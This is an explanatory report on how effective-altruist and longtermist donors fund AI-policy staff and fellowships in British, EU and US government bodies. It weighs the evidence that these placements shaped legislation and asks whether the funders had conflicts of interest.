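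Philanthropy remains a secondary source of revenue for RAND as a whole. RAND's revenue for the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million, according to its *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of it, while contributions and foundations together supplied 19%. The $2.5 million gift of May 2025 equaled about 0.5% of the year's revenue.

Those proportions are reassuring about RAND's research on, say, military housing, but they aren't much of a guide to its AI centre. RAND says that the centre starts much of its research itself, with donors' support, so often no government client sets the question. RAND names its larger donors, and it identifies Coefficient Giving as the adviser behind one gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages donor-advised funds. Horizon's tax filings give less detail about similar money. But RAND doesn't publish the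 size of each gift or which centre received it, so an official who asks the AI centre for advice can't look up how much of the centre's budget comes from any one donor.

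## How does placement work in Britain and the European Union?

Longtermist donors also pay for policy work in London and Brussels, but they mostly don't put their own people in ministries. In Britain they have paid for staff who help members of Parliament, while the government has hired AI specialists with public money. In Brussels they pay for placements at think tanks, and some of the people placed there later get official jobs.

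### A parliamentary group with private staff

An all-party parliamentary group is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest. Parliament recognises these groups but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies fund many of the busier ones. Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, after a research project on how other countries' political systems represent future generations. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk hosted the secretariat, and CSER (2018) reported that 18 MPs and peers had joined by the launch.

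Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when paid staff took over. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), written by two of the staff, gives an unusually detailed account of what the private money bought. The group cost £63,500 in the 13 months to June 2021 and employed the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. That is less than half the average cost of one fellow in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class. The money came from two grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more, over $250,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

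The staff did much of what a congressional fellow does. They drafted an op-ed and debate speaking notes for Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, and briefed other members before the same debate. They also helped redesign a bill on the wellbeing of future generations to appeal to Conservatives. Brian and Hilton insist that the group was not a lobby group, because it gave non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cared about the future. But by their own estimate, staff spent 35% of their time on campaigns and 25% on research, which looks a lot like lobbying, even if the MPs welcomed it.

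Brian and Hilton claim two policy successes for the period. The Scottish National Party passed a conference resolution that the staff had helped one of its MPs draft, and its manifesto then promised a law to make public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The British government promised to review how it assesses national risks, after Hilton wrote a paper on the subject. The evidence for the second success is better, because the deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the policy review that contained the promise. But Brian and Hilton thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the government would have made the promise anyway, since their success had come suspiciously easily. They put the cost of a major policy success at about £35,000, but they count a promise to review something as a major success.

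### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British nonprofit think tank that mainly advises the UK government on extreme risks. It employs its own advisers, so officials get their help without the government having to hire them. CLTR has made recommendations to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on how developers of the most advanced AI should manage its risks. It has also sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, and briefed Labour representatives on how a government could organise its risk management.

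The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) lists effective altruism among its inspirations, mainly for its focus on problems that are important, neglected and solvable. It also cites business practice and academic work on catastrophic risk. CLTR chose Cassidy Nelson, who had co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to lead its biosecurity programme, according to the centre's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*.

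The British network was small. Hilton, who worked for the parliamentary group, also contributed to *Future Proof*, a 2021 report whose ideas became the basis for much of CLTR's campaigning on resilience. The group held a launch event for the report. In an online comment, someone from the Cambridge centre credited these organisations with a significant part of the government's interest in extreme risks. That could be true, though it is a colleague's opinion. Because the network was so small, an official who consulted all three organisations was hearing from people who already worked together.

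### The taskforce the state paid for

Britain's biggest recruitment drive was publicly funded. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI, more than Open Philanthropy awarded CSET between 2019 and 2021. The government modelled it on Britain's COVID vaccine taskforce, according to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, helped to design it, TIME reports. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. It soon became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, turned into the AI Safety Institute that November, and is now the AI Security Institute.

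By August 2025 the institute employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* suggests that it grew so fast because it could pay more than the civil service usually does, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. Its hires included Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and by then was also advising Prime Minister Keir Starmer.

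A government that can hire like this has much less need for fellows funded by a donor. But it still has to decide whose judgement to trust on hiring, and the complaints in 2023 were about this.

### Did effective altruists shape Sunak's AI policy?

In September 2023 Politico published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". The next month The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, investigated the people around the taskforce, shortly before Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) argues that effective altruists and big technology companies had together put far-off catastrophes on the agenda in place of harms AI was already causing.

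Two of its four case studies concern effective altruism. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which employed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, at the time. Karnofsky later advised the research centre that Christiano co-founded, and the government chose that centre as a partner for the summit. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism and had mentored people for 80,000 Hours. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reports that Krueger "personally received" this money, but grants of that size to an academic normally pay for a research group.

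The other two cases involve ties to companies. DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, and Google had given millions to the institute of Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers. These ties don't support a claim about effective altruism, and companies often want different things from a government than philosophers worried about catastrophic risk do.

The investigation documents who knew and funded whom, but it doesn't identify a decision that Christiano or Krueger changed. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, 11 days before DSIT named Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, so the summit was planned before much of the recruitment. Clifford was involved earlier, but the complaint about him was mainly about investors.

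DSIT did not respond to The Citizens' request for comment. The taskforce had already said in its first progress report that all its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Clifford defended the summit to MPs the week after it took place, arguing in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that bias and discrimination were safety risks too and that the summit had held sessions on them. Clifford also rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, because models were improving so fast that a year was a long time. These arguments answer the charge that the summit ignored present harms, but they do not address how the government chose its advisers.

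The critics were right that the government's policy had changed. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes how the government moved during 2023 from balancing innovation with risk to focusing primarily on safety. In July 2023, DSIT also disbanded the AI Council, an expert body set up in 2019. The committee thought the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

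The committee also looked into Hogarth, who had invested heavily in AI companies and had agreed to sell holdings in those building advanced models or safety tools. It found no suggestion of a link between these investments, Hogarth's appointment and the later changes in policy. This finding doesn't settle whether a group of like-minded experts influenced the government. On that question, the committee recommended safeguards against "groupthink", such as having outsiders challenge policies before ministers adopt them.

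Later events have made links with companies look more important than links with philanthropy. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) concerns Sunak's application to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. Clifford has taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a government research agency. A UK parliamentary committee has written to ask what the government did to check for conflicts of interest.

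### Talos and the route into Brussels

The British parliamentary group's staff hoped to create an equivalent in the European Parliament, according to Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. But the main longtermist-aligned programme in Brussels is the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2022) presents as a way for effective altruists to start careers in European technology policy. The first fellows could spend about three months at a host organisation or get help applying for jobs, with a stipend of roughly €1,250 to €1,750 a month funded by the Long-Term Future Fund.

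Conrad explains in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that Training for Good later split into two organisations. Talos Network took over the fellowship, while Tarbell supports journalism and publishes Transformer. Some of the most detailed reporting on the European Commission's AI Office therefore comes from a former sister organisation of Talos, which trains people to work in that office.

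Fellows in Talos Network's spring 2026 class had to apply by October 2025, take a 90-minute test, and complete an automated interview and then a live one. The online course ran for eight weeks from January, followed by a week of workshops in Brussels in March. Placements began in April and ran until as late as October. The curriculum starts with forecasts of advanced AI and its dangers, then covers competition law, industrial policy, export controls and jobs. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because many important posts in EU institutions are open only to them. Fellows who can't find a host stay in the programme without a placement.

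Applications for places rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 class, according to Talos Network (2024). Since Talos planned to take 35 to 40 people across two classes, it probably accepted about 2% of applicants. It now trains about 50 people a year. Only some of them get placements, which paid €2,000 a month in 2024, according to *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2024).

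In 2026 Talos added a programme for experienced professionals. People with at least eight years' experience can get a 12-month placement in Brussels at €5,000 a month, and more senior people can train without leaving their jobs, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). Horizon also moved towards senior recruits that year.

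Most hosts are think tanks, such as the Centre for European Policy Studies. Talos pays the fellows, and their hosts may later hire them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Thomas Van Damme* describes a fellow who became an analyst at the think tank where he was placed.

Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) had moved into work on AI policy or safety by late 2025. It names the AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, the OECD and national parliaments among their employers, but doesn't give the number of alumni at any of them. Like Horizon's figures, the 70% includes people at think tanks. One reader of Talos's announcement asked whether the fellows reduce the danger from AI more than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Talos had not listed this question among its uncertainties.

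Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy. Three sets of grants total about $2.6 million: $461,069 (Open Philanthropy, *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*), $662,378 (Open Philanthropy, *Talos Network General Support*) and $1,493,840 (listed by Good Ventures). Talos has been looking for other donors. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and has hosted fellows, recommended $129,000 for Talos in July 2026 (*Talos Network*, 2026).

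The European group AlgorithmWatch accepts in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks deserve attention, but argues that longtermism and effective altruism get outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Talos's curriculum is broader than that criticism might suggest, although it starts with the risks that most concern its main funder.

### How does this compare with Washington?

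European governments usually borrow staff from other public bodies, whereas American agencies may also borrow people whose salaries a nonprofit pays, and both chambers of Congress allow outside fellowships. Norway's digital ministry sent an official, Alex Moltzau, to the AI Office as a "seconded national expert", according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. In Britain, the state research funder, UKRI (2026), is recruiting a researcher to work with the Foreign Office on climate resilience from 2027. These examples show what is normal, but they don't prove that private pay is illegal.

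Talos told donors that some European institutions are wary of fellows whose whole cost is paid by a single American donor, or can't accept them. In late 2025 it therefore asked for €200,000 from other sources for placements in government bodies, enough for ten at its usual cost of €20,000 each. The Future of Life Institute's grant makes Talos less dependent on one donor, but that money is also American.

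Public registers reveal more about Parliament than about think tanks. All-party groups in Britain must declare outside support worth more than £1,500 a year from any one source, so anyone could look up who funded the Future Generations group, just as a Senate form names a fellow's sponsor. The register doesn't show what work the staff did. The public knows that they drafted notes for Hobhouse because Brian and Hilton chose to publish their report.

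Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for paying clients, which leaves out a think tank's own staff. The EU's register is broader, and nonprofits are asked to name their largest donors. Neither register would track a former fellow who gets an ordinary civil service job, and there is little reason it should, since the state then pays the salary.

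Senior advisers' conflicts of interest are a separate problem. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists Clifford's government posts and interests, but the Lords committee asked for a public statement, within six months of any high-profile AI appointment, that the person had dealt with their conflicts of interest.

Permanent civil services are harder to get into. The EU's AI Office had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and was still looking for a head of its safety unit. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be European citizens, and the office faced informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 were good by most standards, but far below what AI companies pay. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*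 that the office must recruit scientists from outside the EU's institutions. That is probably right, though the think tank has an interest in the outcome because it hosts fellows funded by Talos.

People who do get in can stay through a change of government. President Biden's political appointees lost their posts when he left office, whereas the British institute continued under Labour after Sunak's defeat in July 2024. Even Clifford, who was never a permanent official, was leading a review of AI policy for the new government within three weeks of the election. But people sometimes leave secure jobs, and at least two moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025.

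## Have the people placed changed policy?

Fellows have worked in offices that wrote AI bills and export controls, but nobody has published evidence that a fellow changed the content of a law or rule. Fellows may have done so without leaving a public record, because congressional offices rarely reveal who wrote what and a staffer's work usually appears under the member's name.

People on both sides of the argument tend to conflate four claims. The first is that a fellow was present in an office that dealt with AI or biosecurity, and the second is that the fellow worked on a particular measure. The third, a bigger claim, is that the measure turned out differently because of the fellow. The fourth, bigger still, is that this difference changed something in the world, such as which chips a company could sell to China.

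A staff list can show that a fellow worked in an office, and a colleague can confirm what the fellow worked on. Showing that the fellow changed a policy's text requires drafts or a credible account of what the office would have written otherwise. Showing that the change had an effect also requires evidence that the measure took effect and that somebody behaved differently as a result. The table sorts the best-known cases by the strongest claim that the public evidence supports.

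| Strongest claim supported | Host offices |
|---|---|
| A fellow was present, but the office hasn't described the work | Senators Blumenthal, Rounds and Banks |
| The fellow worked on a known subject | Senators Heinrich and Young, House Science Committee, House Foreign Affairs Committee, Bureau of Industry and Security |
| The fellow worked on policy under a named law | Senate Commerce Committee |
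| The fellow changed a measure's content | None known |
| The change affected events | None known |

### The Senate in 2023

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Horizon fellows worked for all three, and for Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI. That September, senators met technology executives and researchers at a forum closed to the press and public. Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows there, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

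Politico concluded that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. Part of its evidence was Open Philanthropy's statement on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". This describes the job, so it is better evidence of what the funder expected than of what any fellow did. The photographs don't add much either, because Heinrich and Rounds were leading on AI and would probably have brought their AI staff regardless of who paid those staff.

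Young's spokesperson told Politico that the senator's fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was mostly helping with Young's work on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff to advance the committee's AI priorities, and it listed innovation and American competitiveness first. Heinrich's office said that the senator decides policy. Rounds's office didn't reply.

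These offices had an obvious reason to play down the role of privately paid staff in an article about a billionaire's influence. Young's account is still fairly persuasive because it is specific and a reporter could check it. The claim that "the senator decides" is less persuasive because it is true of every office and would be true even if a fellow had written the whole bill.

The most informative answer came from a Senate Commerce Committee aide, who said the committee's fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories and supports some AI research. President Biden signed the act in August 2022, about when the first fellows started, so the fellow probably worked more on carrying out the law than on writing it.

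Blumenthal's case would matter most to critics, since his licensing plan closely matched what some people funded by Open Philanthropy wanted. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, only that the senator made his own decisions. But Blumenthal could have got the idea from many people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had urged Congress to adopt licensing. That Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting the plan, so it had no legal effect, whatever the fellow's role.

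Accounts from older programmes suggest that fellows get real work. Tama, in *How My Congressional Fellowship Informed My Research Agenda*, describes drafting letters to foreign leaders and executive branch officials, and helping Representative McGovern advance human rights legislation. Horizon's fellows are unlikely to do much less. A fellow quoted by the American Nuclear Society was more modest about what staff can achieve, saying that Congress's speed depends more on political capital, public sentiment and members' personal views. The society also points out that a bill can take years, so several fellows may work on it in turn. This makes it even harder to credit any one of them.

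### Export controls

The Washington Examiner found that two of Horizon's profiles of former fellows mention export controls. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security and studied whether export controls could reduce risks where AI and biology overlap.

The profiles are good evidence of what the two fellows worked on, though Horizon wrote them to show the programme in a good light and they don't name a bill or rule. The bureau writes and enforces the controls, so a researcher there is closer to the decision than most congressional staff. The data scientist may also have changed what the bureau considered, whether or not any rule changed. An agency focused mainly on weapons and foreign competitors might not have studied AI and biology together without someone who arrived with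 that interest.

Demand for export controls in Congress extends well beyond longtermists. In April 2026, *Action Alert* (2026), from the national security advocacy group FDD Action, urged members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to vote for fifteen export control bills at a single meeting to protect America's technological lead over Beijing. A committee considering fifteen export control bills would almost certainly have worked on the issue without a Horizon fellow. The fellow might have improved a clause or explained a technical threshold, but the published evidence isn't detailed enough to show whether that happened.

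### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would require chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no reply.

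The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but supporters failed to get it into the final package, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). Banks reintroduced it as a separate bill that November. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and wtfvote.us' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action.

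Some of the GAIN AI Act may have taken effect anyway. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks said, in remarks published by his office (2026), that the Commerce Department had put much of the act into its rule on sales of the H-200, a powerful Nvidia chip. He still wanted Congress to write it into law. To credit the fellow with this, one would have to show that the fellow shaped the bill, that the bill shaped the rule, and that the rule changed who got the chips. Banks's remarks support only the second of these claims, and he has an interest in saying that the government adopted his idea.

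Banks also had his own reasons to write such a bill. Before he joined the Senate in 2025, he served on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a newsletter, *Notes from Senator Jim Banks*, he said the first bill he got through the Senate was meant to keep American technology out of China's hands. His office promoted an article about the GAIN AI Act headlined *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025). In spring 2026 he introduced another chip bill, which *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) again presented as part of an arms race with China.

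Senator Banks's allies had their own reasons to support the GAIN AI Act. Warren explained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that she didn't want American small businesses and startups to have to wait behind China's technology giants for chips. *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025) lists the other original cosponsors of the November bill as Tom Cotton, Chuck Schumer, Dave McCormick and Chris Coons. It seems unlikely that one fellow told all six senators anything they didn't already have a reason to believe.

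Stated reasons aren't conclusive, because a staffer who feared an AI catastrophe would also have advised a Republican senator to talk about China. Even a hawkish senator needs someone to turn a general aim into a workable amendment to export control law. The fellow, Banks's permanent staff, Warren's aides or an outside group could have done that. The evidence strongly suggests that Banks would have pursued some chip bill without the fellow, but it doesn't establish who thought of the right of first refusal or who wrote it. An early draft with the fellow's comments would be more informative than everything published so far.

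RAND's help with President Biden's 2023 executive order is the clearest known case of donor-funded experts contributing text to federal AI policy. Those experts were think-tank researchers, not fellows.

### Fellows who disagree

The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows have published essays against overly burdensome AI regulation and against predictions of catastrophe, but it did not name the writers or the essays. Its source close to Horizon also said that fellows disagree about export controls.

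If the report is right, it refutes the strongest version of the criticism, that Horizon places only people who will push for strict rules to prevent catastrophe. The number of fellows placed would then also be a poor measure of their influence. If six fellows in ten favour a measure and four oppose it, and all are equally persuasive, their net effect is that of two fellows in favour.

But three sceptics among 80 fellows would be enough to make the Examiner's sentence true. The essays also don't show whether the sceptics got jobs as important as those of other fellows. An essay that appeared before selection would suggest that Horizon knowingly chose a critic, while one that appeared years later might only show that the fellow had changed their mind. And someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still help write strict chip controls because they worry about China's army.

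The dissenters make the programme more credible and may correct its mistakes, but some of a longtermist donor's money presumably pays for work opposing rules the donor would like.

### What have former fellows done since?

Funders hoped that fellows would gain influence over the course of their careers, and most of the 80 or so people placed by January 2026 had been in policy for less than four years. The lack of a proven success by 2026 therefore isn't a strong objection. It is also easier to trace a person's career than their effect on an amendment.

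In a 2025 advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that alumni had gone to RAND's graduate school, the GAO, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the biotechnology commission and the Senate Commerce Committee. Both fellows who had worked on export controls received offers to stay in government. The chance to affect catastrophic risk varies greatly among these positions, and a graduate student has almost none for now.

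The biotechnology commission may be the most promising place to look for influence. Young sat on it, his fellow helped him with that work, and at least one other former fellow went to work there. A specialist can also shape the work of a small, temporary body with a narrow subject more easily than that of a busy Senate office. These are only reasons to investigate, since none of the accounts credits a fellow with a recommendation.

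TechCongress publishes a more useful career figure than Horizon does. By December 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows it had placed in Congress, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Horizon's figure of over 90% also counts jobs in think tanks, so the two aren't comparable. A job in Congress doesn't prove that a fellow has influence, but it does show that an office thought the person worth hiring.

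Fellowships are still placing people in important offices. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* describes a 2025 economics graduate who joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as an AI policy fellow through Horizon, the first to win the congressional fellowship straight from an undergraduate degree. That committee handles much of the House's technology legislation. A recent graduate can be very useful there but probably won't set the committee's direction.

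### How much do congressional staff matter?

Political scientists have studied permanent staff much more than fellows. The most relevant study, *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017), used employment records to follow aides from one House member's office to another over seven Congresses, from 1997 to 2010. It treated two members as linked if a senior aide had worked for both within the current Congress or the previous two. It then tested whether linked members behaved more alike than their party, district, seniority and other characteristics would predict.

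Their model, slightly simplified, is:

y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is a member's score, Wy is the average score of the members linked to them, X is their other characteristics and ε is what the model leaves unexplained. The important number is ρ (rho). If it is zero, links make no difference. If it is 0.1, a member whose linked colleagues average one point higher should score 0.1 points higher.

Montgomery and Nyhan estimated ρ for how effectively members moved bills forward and for how conservatively they voted. They first counted only links formed by senior staff, such as chiefs of staff, and then included policy staff. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

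| Outcome | Senior staff only | Senior and policy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative effectiveness | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) |
| Voting record | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Two of the four estimates are clearly above zero, and both are small. If a linked colleague's voting record is one standard deviation more conservative, the model predicts that the member's own record will be about 0.03 standard deviations more conservative.

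Even these effects may not come entirely from staff, because aides may move between members who are already alike. Montgomery and Nyhan tested this by looking at pairs of offices that would later share a senior aide but hadn't yet. Those aides couldn't yet have influenced both offices, so ρ should be zero if staff were the whole cause. They got 0.027, with a range of −0.033 to 0.071. That is consistent with both zero and the 0.043 they had found for real links, and they accept that they can't rule out existing similarity between members as the explanation. The pattern also may not hold everywhere, since legislators who shared personal staff in the state houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico did not consistently vote more alike.

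These results may apply only partly to Horizon fellows. Montgomery and Nyhan counted people with "fellow" in their job title as policy staff, so some temporary fellows may be in the data. But a fellow could affect the results only by working for two House members, as just 12% of senior and policy staff did. The study also excludes the Senate and all committee staff, and therefore most of the cases described above. Party loyalty largely determines a member's overall voting record, so a fellow might have more influence on a technical amendment on which the parties have no settled position, though this is a guess.

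*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) finds that experienced staff help members to pass legislation, with most of the benefit going to committee chairs and the newest members. First-year fellows have expertise in a technology but hardly any experience of Congress. The finding therefore gives more support to the hope that alumni will influence policy later than to claims about what fellows do in their first year.

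A second group of researchers studied what influences the staff themselves. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors and got 101 replies, a response rate of 9.6% (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). They asked each person to estimate what share of constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with polling. Most were badly wrong. For example, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Estimates from those who favoured a policy and those who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points.

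They also ran an experiment to measure contact with campaign donors without making anyone admit to it. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The first half reported 2.84 on average and the second half 3.30, which implies that about 45% had gained a new perspective from a contributor. The sample was so small that the margin of error runs from roughly zero to nearly everyone.

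In another experiment, staff imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% thought the letters represented constituents' opinions at least somewhat, compared with 34% when they came from ordinary constituents and 29% when they came from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each group of respondents had at most 36 people.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues say they did not measure whether staff change policy, and none of their questions concerned AI or fellows. Their findings still suggest one way a fellow could have an effect without drafting anything. A fellow who spends their days thinking about AI disasters may overestimate how many voters worry about them, and may pass that impression on to a busy chief of staff. But senior staff were fairly dismissive of letters from nonprofits. A fellow in the office is in a much better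 position than a letter-writer, but still has to persuade people who may discount the fellow's views because of where the fellow came from.

### A study that could measure the effect

Comparing offices that have fellows with offices that don't would tend to overstate the fellows' influence, because offices already interested in AI are more likely to want one. Representative Nathaniel Moran, for example, was active on AI before he hired his first AI fellow, who is due to start in 2027. Irwin reports that besides his bill on reporting AI incidents, Moran had co-sponsored three export control bills and the Kill Switch Act, which would make leading companies keep the ability to shut down their models.

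Researchers have found a few ways around such problems. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* explains that staffing changes usually affect a whole chamber at once, which leaves no unaffected members for comparison. It uses an exception from 1995, when the House abolished a set of member-run organisations and their leaders lost staff while other members didn't. Adam Zelizer tested the effect of information directly by briefing state legislators on pending bills. The briefed legislators and their office mates became more likely to cosponsor those bills, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. This gives some support to the idea that a well-informed fellow can make a difference, although cosponsoring a bill is much easier than changing what it says.

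Horizon's matching process offers another way to test whether placements change policy. Most fellows receive several offers, so researchers could compare the offices that fellows chose with the ones they turned down. Before the placements began, the researchers would publish a list of the outcomes they planned to count, such as AI bills, amendments, hearing questions and letters to agencies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen offices go from two AI measures a year to five, while the rejected ones go from two to four. The fellows' effect would be one extra measure a year, not three.

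Fellows don't choose offices at random. An ambitious one will prefer the senator who is about to write a major bill. If fellows who liked two offices equally tossed a coin, a study limited to those cases would be much more convincing. Researchers would also have to record whether the rejected office got another fellow, since that would hide part of the effect.

The largest obstacle to measuring the effect of these placements is the small number of cases. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices. A study comparing 15 chosen offices with 15 rejected ones would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about one standard deviation, which is very large. To detect a more plausible effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need about 390 offices in each group, and Congress has only 535 voting members. Pooling several programmes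 would help. With 130 fellows, the number TechCongress has placed, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 0.35 standard deviations.

To learn whether fellows changed the content of measures, which counting the measures wouldn't show, researchers could ask offices to share successive drafts in confidence. Experts who weren't told which offices had fellows could then judge whether each revision made the rules stricter, looser or just clearer. No published evidence now establishes that a fellow changed a bill's content, so even a study of fifteen offices could be useful if it documented one such change well.

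## Do the funders have a conflict of interest?

In 2023 the funders had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense of the term, which doesn't require that anyone act on it. Dustin Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, and the philanthropy that he and Cari Tuna financed was paying for fellows in offices that might end up regulating the company. Nobody has shown that the investment affected which people got placed or what they did in their jobs.

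The public argument began in October 2023 with Brendan Bordelon's investigation for Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It made three charges that critics have repeated since: that the donors stood to gain from rules the fellows they funded might help write, that their worries about future catastrophe were drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, and that paying through Horizon hid where the money came from.

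Only the charge about gain concerns a financial interest. A donor who wants strict rules because he fears human extinction has a policy aim, just as a donor who wants a law against biased hiring software does. A donor can have both a financial interest and a sincere aim, and if both give him reason to support the same law, we can infer very little about his motives from his support.

Much of the early reaction ignored this distinction. Within days Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, told Fortune's readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Lazzaro compared the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon's budget for 2023 was about 6% of that sum. The comparison also assumes that a philanthropist who fears AI wants what technology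 companies want, which is the point in dispute.

On their online forum, effective altruists disagreed about the article. Some thought Politico had demanded less evidence from the critics than from the defenders. One complained that a few minutes of searching would have turned up serious work on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Another thought it reasonable to ask about the investments, board seats and family ties, but guessed, with 70% confidence, that Horizon would look no riskier than other attempts by companies and foundations to influence Congress.

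### The ties in 2023, and what became of them

The connection to OpenAI was older. In 2016 its chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). The $30 million was a grant for safety work, so Open Philanthropy received no shares for it. In 2023 Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, was a director of both Asana and OpenAI.

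The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021 and served as a nonvoting board observer. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's grantmaker on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors.

| Tie in October 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
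|---|---|
| Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic | He and Tuna moved them to an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, married to Anthropic's president | Anthropic has hired him |
| Open Philanthropy's past grant to OpenAI | Moskovitz has fallen out with OpenAI's leaders |
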